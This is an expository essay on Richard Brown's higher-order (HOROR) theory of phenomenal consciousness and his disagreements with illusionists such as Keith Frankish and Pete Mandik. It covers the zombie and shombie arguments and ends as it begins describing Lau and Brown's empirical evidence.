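# Richard Brown's Exchanges with Illusionists about Phenomenal Consciousness

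## What Brown and the illusionists each say about consciousness

Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like for someone to have an experience, such as seeing red or being in pain. Most philosophers who write about it are phenomenal realists, who accept that it exists but disagree about its nature. Illusionists hold that it does not exist but seems to, because introspection, our ability to notice our own mental states, misrepresents what goes on in us. The philosopher Richard Brown is a realist with an unusual account of what phenomenal consciousness consists in, and he has discussed it with illusionists and other sceptics on his podcast, *Consciousness Live!*.

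Brown is a professor at LaGuardia Community College and in the cognitive neuroscience programme of the Graduate Center, both part of the City University of New York. He defends his theory in the book *Consciousness as Representing One's Mind* (Brown 2025), which has chapters on what the relevant mental representations contain and on how the theory applies to the brain. He also sorts rival theories of the same family into a new taxonomy, and asks throughout which experimental results would count against them.

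The philosopher Keith Frankish proposed the name "illusionism" in 2016 for a view that Daniel Dennett had long defended. On his website, Frankish sums up the view by calling consciousness "real and wonderful, but not what it seems". He and another philosopher, Philip Goff, joined Brown on the podcast in 2019.

A cook looking at a ripe tomato can illustrate both views. Her visual system registers its colour and shape, and she can pick it out from the green ones and reach for it. There also seems to be a way the tomato looks to her, red and round. Renero and Brown (2022), in *A HOROR Theory for Introspective Consciousness*, use the same example and give definitions that every party can accept. A creature is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for that creature, and the phenomenal character of an experience is what that particular experience is like for the creature. The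 cook's visual representation of the tomato is a first-order state, which is a mental state about the world or the body.

### Frankish's case for illusionism

The philosopher David Chalmers coined the term "hard problem" for the question of why information processing in the brain should feel like anything. Even if neuroscience completely explained how the cook tells the tomato from its leaves, remembers its name and moves her hand, it would still seem to make sense to ask why the tomato looks red to her and not green, or why looking at it feels like anything.

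In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) compares theories of consciousness to the ways a scientist might respond to apparent psychokinesis, in which people seem to move objects by thought. She could accept the power as real and revise physics to fit it, accept it as real and explain it by known forces such as electromagnetism, or suppose that it is a trick and find out how the trick works. The same choices exist for the felt redness in the cook's experience. Radical realists, including dualists, accept it as real and want new science or new metaphysics. Conservative realists also accept it as real but expect ordinary cognitive science to explain it. Illusionists think the felt redness does not exist, so they replace the hard problem with what Frankish calls the illusion problem, which is to explain why experiences seem to have phenomenal properties and why the impression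 is so vivid.

In any solution, the introspective states that produce the illusion cannot themselves have a felt quality. If the cook's impression of felt redness itself had felt redness, the illusionist would still have to explain that quality. So Frankish uses "seems" in a functional sense, meaning that the cook is in states that lead her to judge, remember and react as though her experience had such a quality.

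Frankish calls the property that triggers those states in her "quasi-phenomenal". Quasi-phenomenal redness, for example, is the physical property of her experience, possibly a messy and complex one, that typically triggers an introspective representation of phenomenal redness. The property itself has no felt quality, and explaining it is an ordinary scientific task.

The term also marks the line between strong and weak illusionism. A weak illusionist thinks that the felt redness is real and physical, and that introspection is wrong only in presenting it as private, indescribable and intrinsic (independent of its relations to anything else). A strong illusionist thinks that introspection is wrong about there being any felt redness at all. Frankish defends the strong view. He asks weak illusionists what is left of the redness, once it is no longer considered private, indescribable or intrinsic,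 beyond a physical property that makes people believe in it. If nothing is left, their view is the same as the strong one; otherwise, they must explain what is left and how it could be physical. Frankish doubts that they can, and he suspects that higher-order theories, the family Brown's belongs to, are implicitly illusionist.

His positive case rests mainly on two arguments. One starts from a claim many anti-physicalists concede, that a complete physical account of the brain would explain everything people say and believe about their experiences, including the belief that no science could capture how a tomato looks. If people would hold those beliefs whether or not a non-physical redness existed, the beliefs aren't evidence for it. This is a strong argument against a non-physical redness, but not against a realist view that identifies phenomenal consciousness with something in the brain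 that helps cause the beliefs.

Frankish's other argument has a wider target. He argues that when a property resists physical explanation and can be detected from only one perspective, the simplest hypothesis is that it is an illusion. He adds that we could well be wrong about felt redness, because it could affect thought, memory or speech only if the mind represented it, and representations can be false. Chalmers responds that we are directly acquainted with phenomenal properties, with no representation in between. Frankish replies that such acquaintance would have no effect on what we think or say. The cook has to represent the redness to think or talk about it, and that representation does not inherit the certainty of acquaintance. This reply seems right, but it shows only that her reports could be mistaken. To conclude that they are mistaken, Frankish still needs his first argument, which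 applies only to properties that resist physical explanation, and a realist with a good physical theory of the redness would deny that it does.

Frankish accepts that people consciously see tomatoes and feel pain, and that these episodes matter to them, though critics often accuse illusionists of denying consciousness outright. He rejects the theory that such episodes involve awareness of private mental qualities. He accepts that there is something it is like to see a tomato if that means that the person is aware of seeing it through introspective mechanisms, but not if it means that the experience has a qualitative property. He therefore has to say that we are zombies in the philosophers' technical sense, creatures that match us physically but lack phenomenal consciousness. But he denies that a zombie would be "dark inside", because he thinks an inner life like ours consists in a kind of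 self-awareness that zombies would share.

Frankish also does not want people to stop talking about how things feel. He thinks everyday talk about the quality of experience is similar to talk about fiction. A theatregoer can sensibly call King Lear's anguish heartbreaking, although nobody on the stage was in anguish.

The 2016 article defends a research programme but does not solve the illusion problem. In an interview with Katarína Sklutová, published as *Illusionism and Its Place in Contemporary Philosophy of Mind* (2022), Frankish outlined the solution he prefers. Seeing the tomato sets off a broad pattern of reactions in the cook, including expectations, associations, emotions and readiness to act. He thinks humans evolved a capacity to monitor such reactions, which helped them tell one another how things had affected them and plan for good experiences. The monitoring produces only a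 simplified sketch of the pattern. The cook can recognise the pattern and compare it with others, but she cannot tell that it is a pattern of reactions, so she takes it for a simple quality. Because this information reaches her together with visual information, the quality seems to belong to the tomato. Frankish offers this hypothesis as one of many possible solutions, and psychologists would still have to test it.

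### The transitivity principle and Rosenthal's theory

Mental states about mental states are also central for higher-order theorists. A higher-order theory explains consciousness in terms of higher-order representations, which are mental states that represent oneself as being in another mental state.

Suppose a picture of a tomato flashes up too briefly for someone to notice, yet she reads the word "tomato" a little faster a moment later. Her visual system represented the tomato, but she was in no way aware of seeing it, and few people would say she consciously saw it. Such cases motivate the transitivity principle, that a conscious state is one its subject is aware of being in. In *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025) add that this awareness must seem direct, because someone who learns from a trusted friend that she is jealous may become aware of her jealousy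 without it becoming conscious. The subject must also be aware of *herself* as being in the state, since being aware of someone else's jealousy would not make that jealousy conscious. The principle can look circular, because it seems to explain consciousness in terms of consciousness. Weisberg and Rosenthal answer that representing a thing is enough to make one aware of it in the sense they need, and that a representation can do this without being conscious.

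David Rosenthal, who has defended a higher-order theory since 1986, holds that the awareness takes the form of a thought. When the cook consciously sees the tomato, she has a first-order visual state and a separate thought that she is seeing red. This thought comes spontaneously and is seldom conscious, because she would need a further thought about it for it to be conscious. Rosenthal can therefore explain the sensory qualities of vision separately from what makes them conscious. He explains the qualities by their role in telling colours apart, and their being conscious by the higher-order thought.

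Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University and a critic of higher-order theories, divides them into modest and ambitious ones by how much they are meant to explain. A modest theory covers only state consciousness, the property a mental state has when its subject is suitably aware of being in it. It leaves room for Block's opinion that a sensation can have a felt side without being conscious in that sense. An ambitious theory is also meant to explain phenomenal consciousness. Rosenthal's theory and Brown's are both ambitious. In *Conceptualizing Consciousness*, Berger and Brown defend this ambition by extending the transitivity principle. They argue that if the cook were in no way aware of seeing the tomato, there would be nothing it was like for her to see it. This is unlikely to persuade Block, because it is the claim he disputes, though many people will find it natural.

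### Brown's HOROR theory

In *The HOROR Theory of Phenomenal Consciousness* (2015), Brown holds that phenomenal consciousness consists in having a suitable higher-order representation. HOROR stands for "Higher-Order Representation Of a Representation". When someone has a vivid experience of red, this representation has roughly the content "I, myself, am having this visual representation of red". It resembles a thought and has assertoric force, which means that it presents its content as true, as a belief does. It must also be seemingly non-inferential, which means it must not seem to the person that she worked out from evidence that she is seeing red.

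Brown uses this content to explain two aspects of her experience. Its subjective character is its being *for her*, which comes from her representing herself as the one who is in the state. Its phenomenal character is whatever distinguishes it from an experience of green or of a trumpet's sound, and comes from the rest of the content. If she represented herself as having a visual representation of green, her experience would be of green whatever her first-order state was, and Brown accepts that this holds even when the first-order state does not exist. Closer To Truth's web summary of the theory, *Brown's "HOROR" Higher-Order Representationalism*, wrongly says that the subject need only represent that some representation is going on, not the content of the first-order state. On Brown's own wording, "red" is part of what she represents, and without it he could not explain how red experiences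 differ from green ones.

In the tomato case, Renero and Brown give the content as approximately "I am seeing a red round object". This helps explain why the redness seems to be out there on the tomato, which any theory has to respect. The cook represents herself as being in a state that presents her with a red object, so she seems to be aware of a red object. Renero and Brown also say that to be in a phenomenally conscious state with a certain character is just to have an appropriate higher-order representation that one is in that state, with that character. Read literally, this makes the phenomenally conscious state the one that the cook ascribes to herself. In the 2015 paper, however, she ascribes a first-order state to herself, and the phenomenally conscious state is the higher-order representation. The worked example later in Renero and Brown's paper follows the 2015 version, so that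 is the version to keep in mind.

Brown disagrees with Rosenthal about that choice of state. In the ordinary case, Brown says, the cook's first-order state is state-conscious because she represents herself as being in it. Her higher-order representation is phenomenally conscious, although she is usually unaware of having it. In *phenomenally hot*, a blog post, Brown reports an objection from Jacob Berger, who used a comparison of Rosenthal's. An umpire who calls a runner out makes the runner out without being out himself, and Berger asked why a thought that makes another state conscious should be conscious itself. Brown agrees about state consciousness, but he thinks the higher-order thought is the only possible answer to the question of which state there is something it is like to be in.

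Weisberg and Rosenthal think Brown's theory conflicts with ordinary usage. Conscious pains are the standard example of phenomenal consciousness, but on his theory there is nothing it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain. They allow that the disagreement may be verbal, and Berger and Brown call the competing readings "effectively interchangeable". That seems fair for explaining what the cook's experience is like, since both sides agree that the higher-order content determines this. The difference matters more for whether phenomenal consciousness exists. Weisberg and Rosenthal say the conscious state is the one a person seems to themselves to be in, and they accept that this state may not exist. Brown instead ties phenomenal consciousness to the higher-order state, which does exist.

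Brown insists that he is a realist and "could not be further from eliminativism", though identifying the felt side of experience with a higher-order representation may sound like denying that the felt side exists. He thinks phenomenal consciousness is what we are most certain of, and he offers his theory as a hypothesis about its nature. He finds this no more surprising than physicists' discovery that there is no absolute simultaneity. Someone who thought the representations were non-physical could also hold the hypothesis, though the 2025 book has an appendix arguing against non-physicalism.

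Brown believes the theory mainly because it explains why experience is like something *for* the person who has it, which he thinks first-order theories do not. He also borrows an argument from Rosenthal about wine. People who learn new words for flavours often come to taste differences they had missed, which would make sense if the concepts they apply to their own experience help determine what it is like. Brown admits that the new concepts might have this effect by changing the first-order states, and that experiments will have to settle the question.

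| Claim about the cook and the tomato | Brown | Frankish |
|---|---|---|
| She has a first-order state that represents the tomato | Affirms, for the ordinary case | Affirms |
| She consciously sees the tomato | Affirms | Affirms |
| There is something it is like for her to see it | Affirms | Affirms if this means functional self-awareness; denies if it means a felt quality |
| Her experience has phenomenal redness | Affirms: it is the content of her higher-order representation | Denies: it has only quasi-phenomenal redness |
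| What a theory has to explain | What phenomenal consciousness consists in | Why phenomenal consciousness seems to exist |

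## The discussion with Keith Frankish and Philip Goff

The episode "Keith Frankish and Philip Goff Live!" runs for two hours and 18 minutes. Play Podcasts' *Consciousness Live!* feed page dates it 9 October 2019 and gives its subject as "all things Illusionism". The conversation probably took place some weeks earlier, because Brown posted four episodes on 9 October, and Goff's list of his recorded appearances, *Complete Archive*, puts this one under 13 September with a link to a video. No transcript seems to exist, so any written account of how the three disagree has to rely on their papers, posts and interviews, and they may have argued differently on air.

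Brown and Frankish had debated before on the website Philosophy TV, whose videos Goff says are all gone. Brown described that conversation in an interview with the magazine 3:AM. He came away thinking they disagreed about whether there is a neutral conception of consciousness that every side could use to pick out what a theory has to explain. Brown thinks there must be one. By his account, Frankish denied it, though he later partly conceded the point.

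Goff defends panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a fundamental feature of all physical matter. Although this seems far from illusionism, Goff (2014) explained in *Could Consciousness be an Illusion?* that he and Frankish agree that no conventional scientific theory could account for consciousness. The two had talked at length at a conference on a sailing boat in the Arctic, where most of the philosophers were illusionists. Goff infers from their shared premise that conventional science leaves something out, while Frankish infers that what it seems to leave out doesn't exist. Brown rejects the premise because he thinks an ordinary theory of mental representation might account for consciousness.

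Goff's *Is Realism about Consciousness Compatible with a Scientifically Respectable World View?* responds to Frankish's 2016 article. Goff says he is inclined to think illusionism obviously false and even self-defeating, but he devotes the paper to arguing that realism like his need not conflict with science. In his view, physics describes what matter does, and consciousness could be part of what matter is in itself. In *Not Disillusioned*, his reply to his commentators, Frankish (2016) conceded that such a view can be consistent with science. But he called it a "fifth wheel", since it predicts nothing about how physical things behave and rests on introspective data that people cannot compare with one another. The disagreement has stayed friendly, and by the time Maden (2021) interviewed them, the two were hosting an online show together, *Mind Chat*.

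### Zombies, shombies and anti-zombies

Brown and Frankish have an argument in common. Each of them separately came up with the same reply to the zombie argument, Chalmers's best-known argument against physicalism. Cortesi (2026), in *The Conceivability Wars*, sets it out roughly like this:

1. We can conceive of zombies, physical duplicates of us without phenomenal consciousness.
2. If we can conceive of zombies, they are possible.
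3. If zombies are possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

Physicalism here means that the physical facts suffice for consciousness. If it is true, any world with all our physical facts and nothing added must contain conscious people, so physicalism is false if even one zombie world is possible.

Brown's reply uses "shombies", which are physical duplicates of us that have nothing non-physical about them and are conscious in just the way we are. Frankish calls them "anti-zombies". The argument then runs the other way:

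1. We can conceive of a world that has all the physical facts of ours and nothing else, and whose people are conscious.
2. If we can conceive of such a world, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, the physical facts suffice for consciousness.
4. So consciousness is physical.

Cortesi concludes more cautiously that anti-physicalism is possibly false. Frankish (2005), in a handout for a talk, concluded that "Consciousness is physical". The stronger conclusion follows because the same physical facts cannot both suffice for consciousness and fail to suffice, so zombies are impossible if shombies are possible. Defenders of the zombie argument rely on the step from conceivability to possibility, so they can't accept that both creatures are conceivable. Frankish's handout concludes that they must deny that anti-zombies are conceivable. He published the argument two years later as *The anti-zombie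 argument* (2007).

In the 3:AM interview, Brown traces the argument to a dispute with Richard Chappell, then a graduate student, on Brown's blog, *Philosophy Sucks!* People kept telling Brown that they could conceive of zombies, and he wanted to show them how that sounded to him, not to prove physicalism. He suspects that they are imagining something else, perhaps creatures very like us that lack higher-order awareness. They could rule this out only if they already knew that higher-order theories were false. In the comments on *The Problem of Zombie Minds* (2011), a post on the Brains blog, he adds that anyone who says zombies lack consciousness simply by hypothesis has defined consciousness as non-physical from the start.

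Chalmers objected that zombies are easier for the untrained mind to conceive of than shombies. Brown reports this objection in *Shombies and Illuminati*, another post on the Brains blog. He replies that some of his students find shombies natural, and that it would hardly matter if they didn't. Nobody would reject the heliocentric theory because it takes some physics to see how it could be true. Brown thinks that what people can conceive of here depends on the theories they have absorbed, and that philosophers should set such arguments aside and test the theories.

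That seems a good answer to the zombie argument as people usually state it. But Cortesi thinks Chalmers's version assumes "phenomenal essentialism", the thesis that thinking of an experience by how it feels puts one in a position to grasp what it essentially is. He argues that reductive physicalists cannot accept both this thesis and another of Chalmers's assumptions while holding that zombies are inconceivable. They would have to deny the thesis or explain away its appeal, which Cortesi considers strong. Brown's theory already commits him to denying it, because he leaves the nature of phenomenal consciousness to be discovered through theorizing.

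Brown and Frankish also agree less than they seem to. In the interview, Brown asks what kind of consciousness Frankish has in mind when he conceives of anti-zombies. If it is only the kind that Dennett would accept, the two are conceiving of different things, because shombies are supposed to have the kind that dualists think we have. In his later work, from 2016 on, Frankish accepts that we are zombies in the technical sense. If we are, a bare physical duplicate of our world has no phenomenal consciousness, and shombies as Brown means them are impossible. Frankish can still use the argument against a dualist, but he can't accept its conclusion about phenomenal consciousness.

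### Frankish's dilemma

Frankish had doubts about the neutral conception by July 2007. In *Qualia*, a guest post on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, Frankish (2007) distinguished three notions of qualia, the felt qualities of experience, and named them like soft drinks. "Classic" qualia are intrinsic, impossible to describe and accessible only to the person who has them. "Zero" qualia are whatever properties of our experiences dispose us to judge that they have classic qualia. "Diet" qualia are meant to fall in between, as the way an experience feels with no commitment to any of the classic features. Many physicalists say they want to explain diet qualia. Frankish wrote that he understood the classic and zero notions but not the diet one. In *Quining diet qualia*, Frankish (2012) argued at length that nothing phenomenal is left once the classic features are gone.

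Frankish later asked weak illusionists the same question, what is left of the cook's redness without those features. If what is left is a quality that she just knows from the inside and could never convey to anyone else, it has the classic features after all. If it is only whatever leads her to judge that the tomato looks a certain way, illusionists believe in it too. Frankish concludes that physicalists and their opponents really disagree about what there is to explain, and that talk of diet qualia hides this from both sides.

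Brown rejects both descriptions. He tells 3:AM that he is happy to side with Dennett against qualia defined as intrinsic, ineffable and private, but says in the same answer that physicalists should not settle for less than what dualists are talking about. His 2015 paper indicates how he hopes to do both. He suggests going through twenty years of literature and replacing the word "qualia" with "higher-order representation of oneself as instantiating first-order mental representations". He says the resulting claims would be true on his theory. Even the intuition that consciousness is intrinsic would survive in a harmless form, because the felt side of the higher-order representation does not depend on any relation to a first-order state.

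This gives the middle notion some content. The cook's higher-order representation is a state she is in now, whether or not she goes on to judge anything about her experience, so it is more than a disposition to judge. Nothing about it has to be private or indescribable. Frankish might complain that other moderate realists have failed to say what they mean, but that complaint doesn't apply to Brown. He can still object that Brown has described a representation of redness and called it redness. Frankish writes in *Not Disillusioned*, "We don't have phenomenal properties, only representations of them".

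That reply leaves it unclear whether Frankish should count Brown as a realist. Frankish welcomes an argument by the philosopher Amber Ross that real properties do not come into being just because someone thinks they are there. By her test, a theory is illusionist if it lets a person's beliefs about her experience help determine what the experience is like. Brown's theory, on which the higher-order representation alone determines what seeing the tomato is like, seems to meet that test. But Frankish also considers the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who says that a feel comes into existence with the representation of it. Frankish writes that Humphrey is a realist if he means that the representation creates or constitutes the feel, and Brown says something close to this about the cook.

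Brown has the better claim to the realist label. A representation of the cook's visual state fixes what her experience is like, and this representation is not a belief about what the experience is like. If she later reflects on her experience and misdescribes it, her mistake does not change what it was like.

### Whether the appearance is enough

Realists have a quick reply to the complaint that Brown offers only a representation of redness. They say that a thing that feels like pain surely is pain, whereas something can look like water without being water. Chalmers, whom Cortesi quotes, finds it plausible that "anything that feels like consciousness is consciousness". Brown tells 3:AM about a talk in which the philosopher John Searle asked whether he had to pinch himself and publish the results to refute Dennett. Brown, then an undergraduate, thought that was exactly how to do it.

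The 2015 paper makes this thought part of the theory. Because the cook represents herself as being in states with various mental qualities, "it will appear to one as though one has these various mental qualities". Brown identifies phenomenal consciousness with this appearance, so on this view an illusionist who says that redness merely appears to her has granted everything Brown asserts.

Frankish accepts that such an appearance exists in his functional sense of "seems", but a realist who says the appearance has a felt quality of its own assumes what Frankish denies. Brown's description of the mechanism supports only the functional sense, so an illusionist could accept all of it. Brown then identifies the functional appearance with the felt quality, and the real issue is whether he is justified in doing so.

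In *Phenomenal Consciousness*, an online exchange with Frankish, the naturalist writer Tom Clark says that pessimism about such identifications drives Frankish's illusionism, and he gives higher-order theories as an example. Frankish's reply to another critic, the philosopher Jesse Prinz, is consistent with this. Prinz argued that scientists infer identities from correlations and partial explanations rather than deducing them, and that they could infer an identity for consciousness in the same way if a physicalist theory explained enough features of experience. Frankish answered that a good identity should become intelligible in the end, and that a theory that leaves out the felt quality itself is "too partial". Brown in effect sides with Prinz, since his paper offers the identity as a hypothesis that philosophical reasoning and experiments could support. Brown can explain why the redness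 seems to be *the cook's*, which is an advantage. But he doesn't show why representing oneself as seeing red should feel like anything, so the explanatory gap remains by Frankish's standard.

Prinz also pressed illusionists on what the appearances are. If they are phenomenal states, illusionists have not got rid of phenomenal consciousness. If they are beliefs, they seem too coarse, because we can see many more shades of red than we have beliefs about. Frankish suggested that introspection might get its detail from the sensory representations, and admitted that this was "hand-waving". Brown has the same difficulty, because his higher-order representation resembles a thought but has to contain every shade that the cook consciously sees.

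Some illusionists go further and deny that the realist position makes sense. In *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, Shabasson (2024) says that most philosophers believe in a felt state, the subject's awareness of that state, and the subject's knowledge of what it is like. He examines four realist pictures of consciousness and argues that each is incoherent. This kind of challenge is hard to apply to Brown, because he does not separate the felt state from the awareness. On his theory, the cook's awareness of her visual state is the felt state.

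### How much of the dispute is verbal

Frankish's 2016 article challenged realists to define phenomenal consciousness substantively but without dubious theory. Schwitzgebel responded in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* with a definition by example. He counts sensory experiences, mental images, vivid emotions and dreams as conscious. His examples of what isn't conscious are the release of growth hormone, knowledge that one isn't currently thinking about, and the visual system's reaction to a picture masked by another image. He defines phenomenal consciousness as the most obvious feature, in everyday psychological terms, that all the conscious examples have and the others lack.

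Frankish accepted Schwitzgebel's definition. He wrote that Schwitzgebel had found what theories of consciousness should be about, and that realists and illusionists could both adopt the definition. His only objection was that it didn't meet his challenge, because an illusionist can say that the shared feature is only quasi-phenomenal. He gave a similar answer to Martine Nida-Rümelin, a dualist who proposed to pick out consciousness by pointing to examples such as pain and sadness. Frankish conceded "a very weak kind of realism" about whatever the pointing picks out.

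By 2016, then, Frankish had accepted the kind of neutral conception that, according to Brown, he had once denied. In a footnote to his 2015 paper, Brown says that if people use "phenomenal consciousness" neutrally, everyone in the debate agrees that it exists. Brown and Frankish therefore both think that the cook is phenomenally conscious in Schwitzgebel's sense, and that she is not if the term means that her experience has a private, indescribable and intrinsic quality. Much of their apparent dispute over whether consciousness exists disappears once they settle on either meaning.

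Brown's comparison of his theory with the discovery that there is no absolute simultaneity illustrates this. One could say that simultaneity exists but depends on the observer's state of motion, or that simultaneity as people had conceived of it does not exist, and physicists don't need to choose between these descriptions. Frankish's example works the same way. He tells Clark that looking for a feel apart from our psychological reactions is like looking for a university apart from its buildings. But universities exist, and a realist can reply that feels exist too and consist of such reactions.

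David Papineau and Christopher Devlin Brown (not Richard Brown) have reached a similar verdict about a related dispute. According to *Illusionism and types of physicalism*, a summary of their paper reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, they argue that there is no fact of the matter about whether illusionism is correct or the kind of physicalism on which experience is physical but nobody could work that out from a physical description alone. In *Shombies and Illuminati*, Richard Brown suggests that if physicalism and dualism ended up equally simple and equally well supported, the choice between them would probably be "just terminological". He had dualists in mind, but the standard seems to apply at least as well to an illusionist who accepted his whole account of the mechanism.

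By this standard, Goff's disagreement with Brown and Frankish would not count as verbal. He thinks the cook's experience has a nature that no description of her representations and reactions could capture, so settling the meaning of "phenomenal" would not bring him closer to agreeing with either of them.

Brown and Frankish still disagree about whether the cook's mind gets anything wrong. On Brown's theory, what she represents about herself is ordinarily true, because she really does have a visual representation of red. Frankish thinks that introspection presents her with a simple quality that nothing in her has. The dispute is about the content of a mental state, so agreeing on what to call consciousness would not end it. If Brown is right, the only errors left for an illusionist to explain are in the conclusions people later draw about their experiences. But then Brown needs another explanation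 of why the redness seems so unlike anything in a brain. Settling the dispute would require a theory of how introspective representations get their content, and Frankish told Katalin Balog, another of his critics, that providing one is a major challenge for illusionism.

They also differ about when the appearance occurs. Brown thinks the cook has the higher-order representation throughout ordinary conscious seeing, even while she is absorbed in chopping and paying no attention to her own mind. Frankish writes that mental states seem to have phenomenal properties "only when introspected", although he allows that some unnoticed monitoring might go on all the time. Researchers could look for experimental evidence bearing on this, such as signs of higher-order representation in people who are busy with a task and are not asked to report what they see.

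## Exchanges with Pete Mandik, François Kammerer and Michael Graziano

Several other sceptics about phenomenal consciousness have been guests on Brown's podcast. Play Podcasts lists two episodes with the philosopher Pete Mandik, on 6 April and 28 May 2020, one with the philosopher François Kammerer on 20 December 2020, and one with the neuroscientist Michael Graziano on 22 January 2024. Only Kammerer's entry lists illusionism as the subject. Play Podcasts also mentions illusionism in its entries for the writer R. Scott Bakker (2019) and the philosopher Daniel Stoljar (2020), as does Audible in its entry for Katalin Balog (March 2026). These episodes seem to have no transcripts either, so the guests' written work is the best guide to how they disagree with Brown.

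### Mandik's qualia quietism

Mandik, who has also written a paper with Brown, rejects both realism and illusionism. In *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism* (2016), he accepts talk of conscious experience in a functional sense, as Frankish does, but thinks the word "phenomenal" means too little for anyone to affirm or deny that phenomenal properties exist. Philosophers explain it using other technical terms, such as "qualitative" and "what-it's-like", and then explain those using "phenomenal". Mandik also sees little evidence that pop stars who sing about knowing what it's like to fall in love are attributing a special kind of property to their mental states.

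Mandik thinks this is worse for illusionists than for realists. A realist can at least tell people to look inward and notice properties like *that*, but an illusionist thinks there is nothing there to point at. The illusionist could say that he means whatever realists are talking about, but realists may not all be talking about the same thing. So Mandik asks Frankish to state what the supposed illusion is an illusion of. Frankish had already acknowledged the problem of how introspective representations get their content, but Mandik is asking what that content is. Explaining how a thought comes to be about cows is a different task from saying that it is about cows.

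Frankish sometimes describes the properties that experiences seem to have, using words such as "magical" or "anomalous". Mandik doubts that experiences seem this way to many people. By contrast, most people who look at the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion see one as longer, and a magician can reliably make a ball seem to vanish from under a cup. When Mandik sees something green, his experience doesn't seem to him to break any laws of nature. An experience might seem strange to someone wondering how a brain process could be an experience of blue, but Mandik thinks that takes too much philosophical sophistication to count as an illusion. He considered calling his view "meta-illusionism", because it implies that illusionists are wrong about there being an illusion. He prefers "qualia quietism", the view that nothing informative can be said with terms like "qualia".

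Frankish later suggested that introspection presents a simple quality which seems to belong to the tomato. This is a better answer than "magical", and many people would agree that the tomato's redness looks simple. But that describes how the tomato looks, and Frankish still has to explain how the cook's *experience* seems to her.

Brown has an easier time with this challenge because he can say, without using the word "phenomenal", that the cook's higher-order representation represents her as having a visual representation of red. Mandik could accept all of that and ask what Brown adds by calling the representation phenomenally conscious. Mandik and Frankish have also discussed the matter on Frankish's podcast, *Mind to Mind* (2022). The episode listing includes segments on the emptiness of "what it is like" talk and on Mandik's concerns about illusionism.

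### The unicorn argument

Mandik had earlier attacked representational theories directly. Mandik (2009), in *Beware of the Unicorn*, argued against higher-order theories such as Rosenthal's roughly like this:

1. If the theory is true, a mental state's being conscious is its being represented.
2. Being conscious is a property that some mental states have.
3. There is no such property as being represented.
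4. So the theory is false.

He runs a parallel argument against first-order theories on which a colour becomes phenomenal by being represented in experience.

Mandik's case for the third premise, the surprising one, starts from the claim that a relation can hold only between things that exist. People can think about unicorns, which don't exist, so thinking about something cannot be a relation between the thinker and the thing. He argues that this leaves nothing for the property of being thought about to consist in. Someone might reply that unicorns exist in other possible worlds, so Mandik turns to square circles, which exist in no possible world, and points out that "thinking about" means the same in both cases.

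One could object that existing things, such as the coffee cup in Mandik's hand when he thinks about it, can still have the property of being represented. Mandik replies that his thought and the cup stand in many relations, including one being heavier than the other. He sees no reason to call any of these the representing relation, unless representation was a relation all along. But a higher-order theorist could single out a relation because it is useful in explanations, such as the one a visual state has to a thought when it fits the thought's description and helped cause the thought. This wouldn't help when the visual state is missing, and the theorist would still have to say whether the person is conscious then.

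Mandik also considers the view that the relevant thoughts have content only if their objects exist, just as the word "this" arguably refers to nothing unless there is something to point at. He objects that such thoughts differ whenever their objects do. Two physically identical cooks looking at tomatoes on identical planets would have different higher-order thoughts, because each would be thinking about their own visual states. If those thoughts determine what seeing is like, the tomatoes should look different to one cook than to the other. Mandik finds it more plausible that they look the same to both.

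Brown avoids the argument by denying its first premise for phenomenal consciousness. On his theory, the cook's experience consists in her *representing* herself as seeing red, and this is a property of a state that exists. Mandik anticipated this reply and thought it might escape the argument, but would give up the transitivity principle, the main reason for believing a higher-order theory. The cook's higher-order thought would be conscious even though she was not aware of having it.

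Brown partly concedes this. He keeps the principle for state consciousness and says that phenomenal consciousness "consists in implementing the transitivity principle", since the cook is aware of herself as seeing red. But he accepts that people usually have phenomenally conscious states that they are in no way aware of being in, and counts this as an advantage. He has a separate reason for the theory, which is that it explains why experience is like something *for* the person who has it.

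Mandik is not in a good position to insist on the principle, because he thinks its appeal is misleading. Every conscious state we know about from the inside is one we are aware of, but this is as trivial as saying that every tree we are aware of is a tree we are aware of. He ended the 2009 paper by suggesting that philosophers look into representing instead of being represented, which is what Brown does. But by 2016 he had come to regard "something it's like" as an empty technical phrase, so he would probably not accept Brown's reason for the theory either.

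The argument may still affect Brown's account of state consciousness, because if Mandik is right, no state has the property of being the target of a higher-order representation. Brown could give up this account, or define state consciousness by some other relation, without changing what he says about phenomenal consciousness.

### An empty representation of red

Brown and Mandik (2012) work out some consequences of Rosenthal's theory in *On Whether the Higher-Order Thought Theory of Consciousness Entails Cognitive Phenomenology*. They quote Rosenthal as accepting that a higher-order thought is enough for there to be something it is like to be in the state it describes, even if that state does not occur. They infer that on his theory a person's actual pain sensation is irrelevant to what being in pain is like for her.

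Brown and Mandik also infer from the higher-order thought theory that conscious thinking must feel like something. If a creature with pains and thoughts but no higher-order thoughts acquires a suitable higher-order thought about its pain, it will consciously hurt. If it acquires one about its thought that it is raining, the theorist has no reason to deny that this also changes what its mental life is like. Brown and Mandik add that anyone who finds the idea of a feeling of thinking confused should conclude that the theory is confused. A realist and a sceptic could both endorse the argument, since it only concerns what follows if the theory is true.

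Suppose the cook is looking at a bare white worktop and nothing in her visual system represents red, but a fault in her brain gives her a higher-order representation with the content "I, myself, am having this visual representation of red". Rosenthal would say that the conscious state is a visual state that doesn't exist. Block thinks this is absurd and that such cases refute higher-order theories. Brown says that the higher-order representation is the phenomenally conscious state, and that for her it is like seeing red, just as it was with the tomato. Her behaviour would differ, because telling colours apart depends mostly on first-order states. She might sincerely say she saw red but be unable to match its shade to a sample.

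An illusionist would say that the cook has only a false representation, which makes her judge and react as though she were having an experience with a felt redness. Brown agrees that the representation is false, since she has no visual representation of red. But on his theory an experience consists in *having* the representation, so she has a real experience even if the representation is false. Frankish sees the case as an ordinary one with an extra mistake added, since he thinks that even when the tomato is there, introspection attributes a felt redness that nothing has.

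### Lau and Brown's evidence

In *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, Brown and Hakwan Lau, who runs a perception laboratory, argue that something close to this really happens. They assume that first-order representations are activity in early sensory areas of the brain, and that higher-order ones depend on the prefrontal cortex and perhaps parietal areas. They then present three kinds of case in which first-order activity seems to be missing or too weak to explain what people report.

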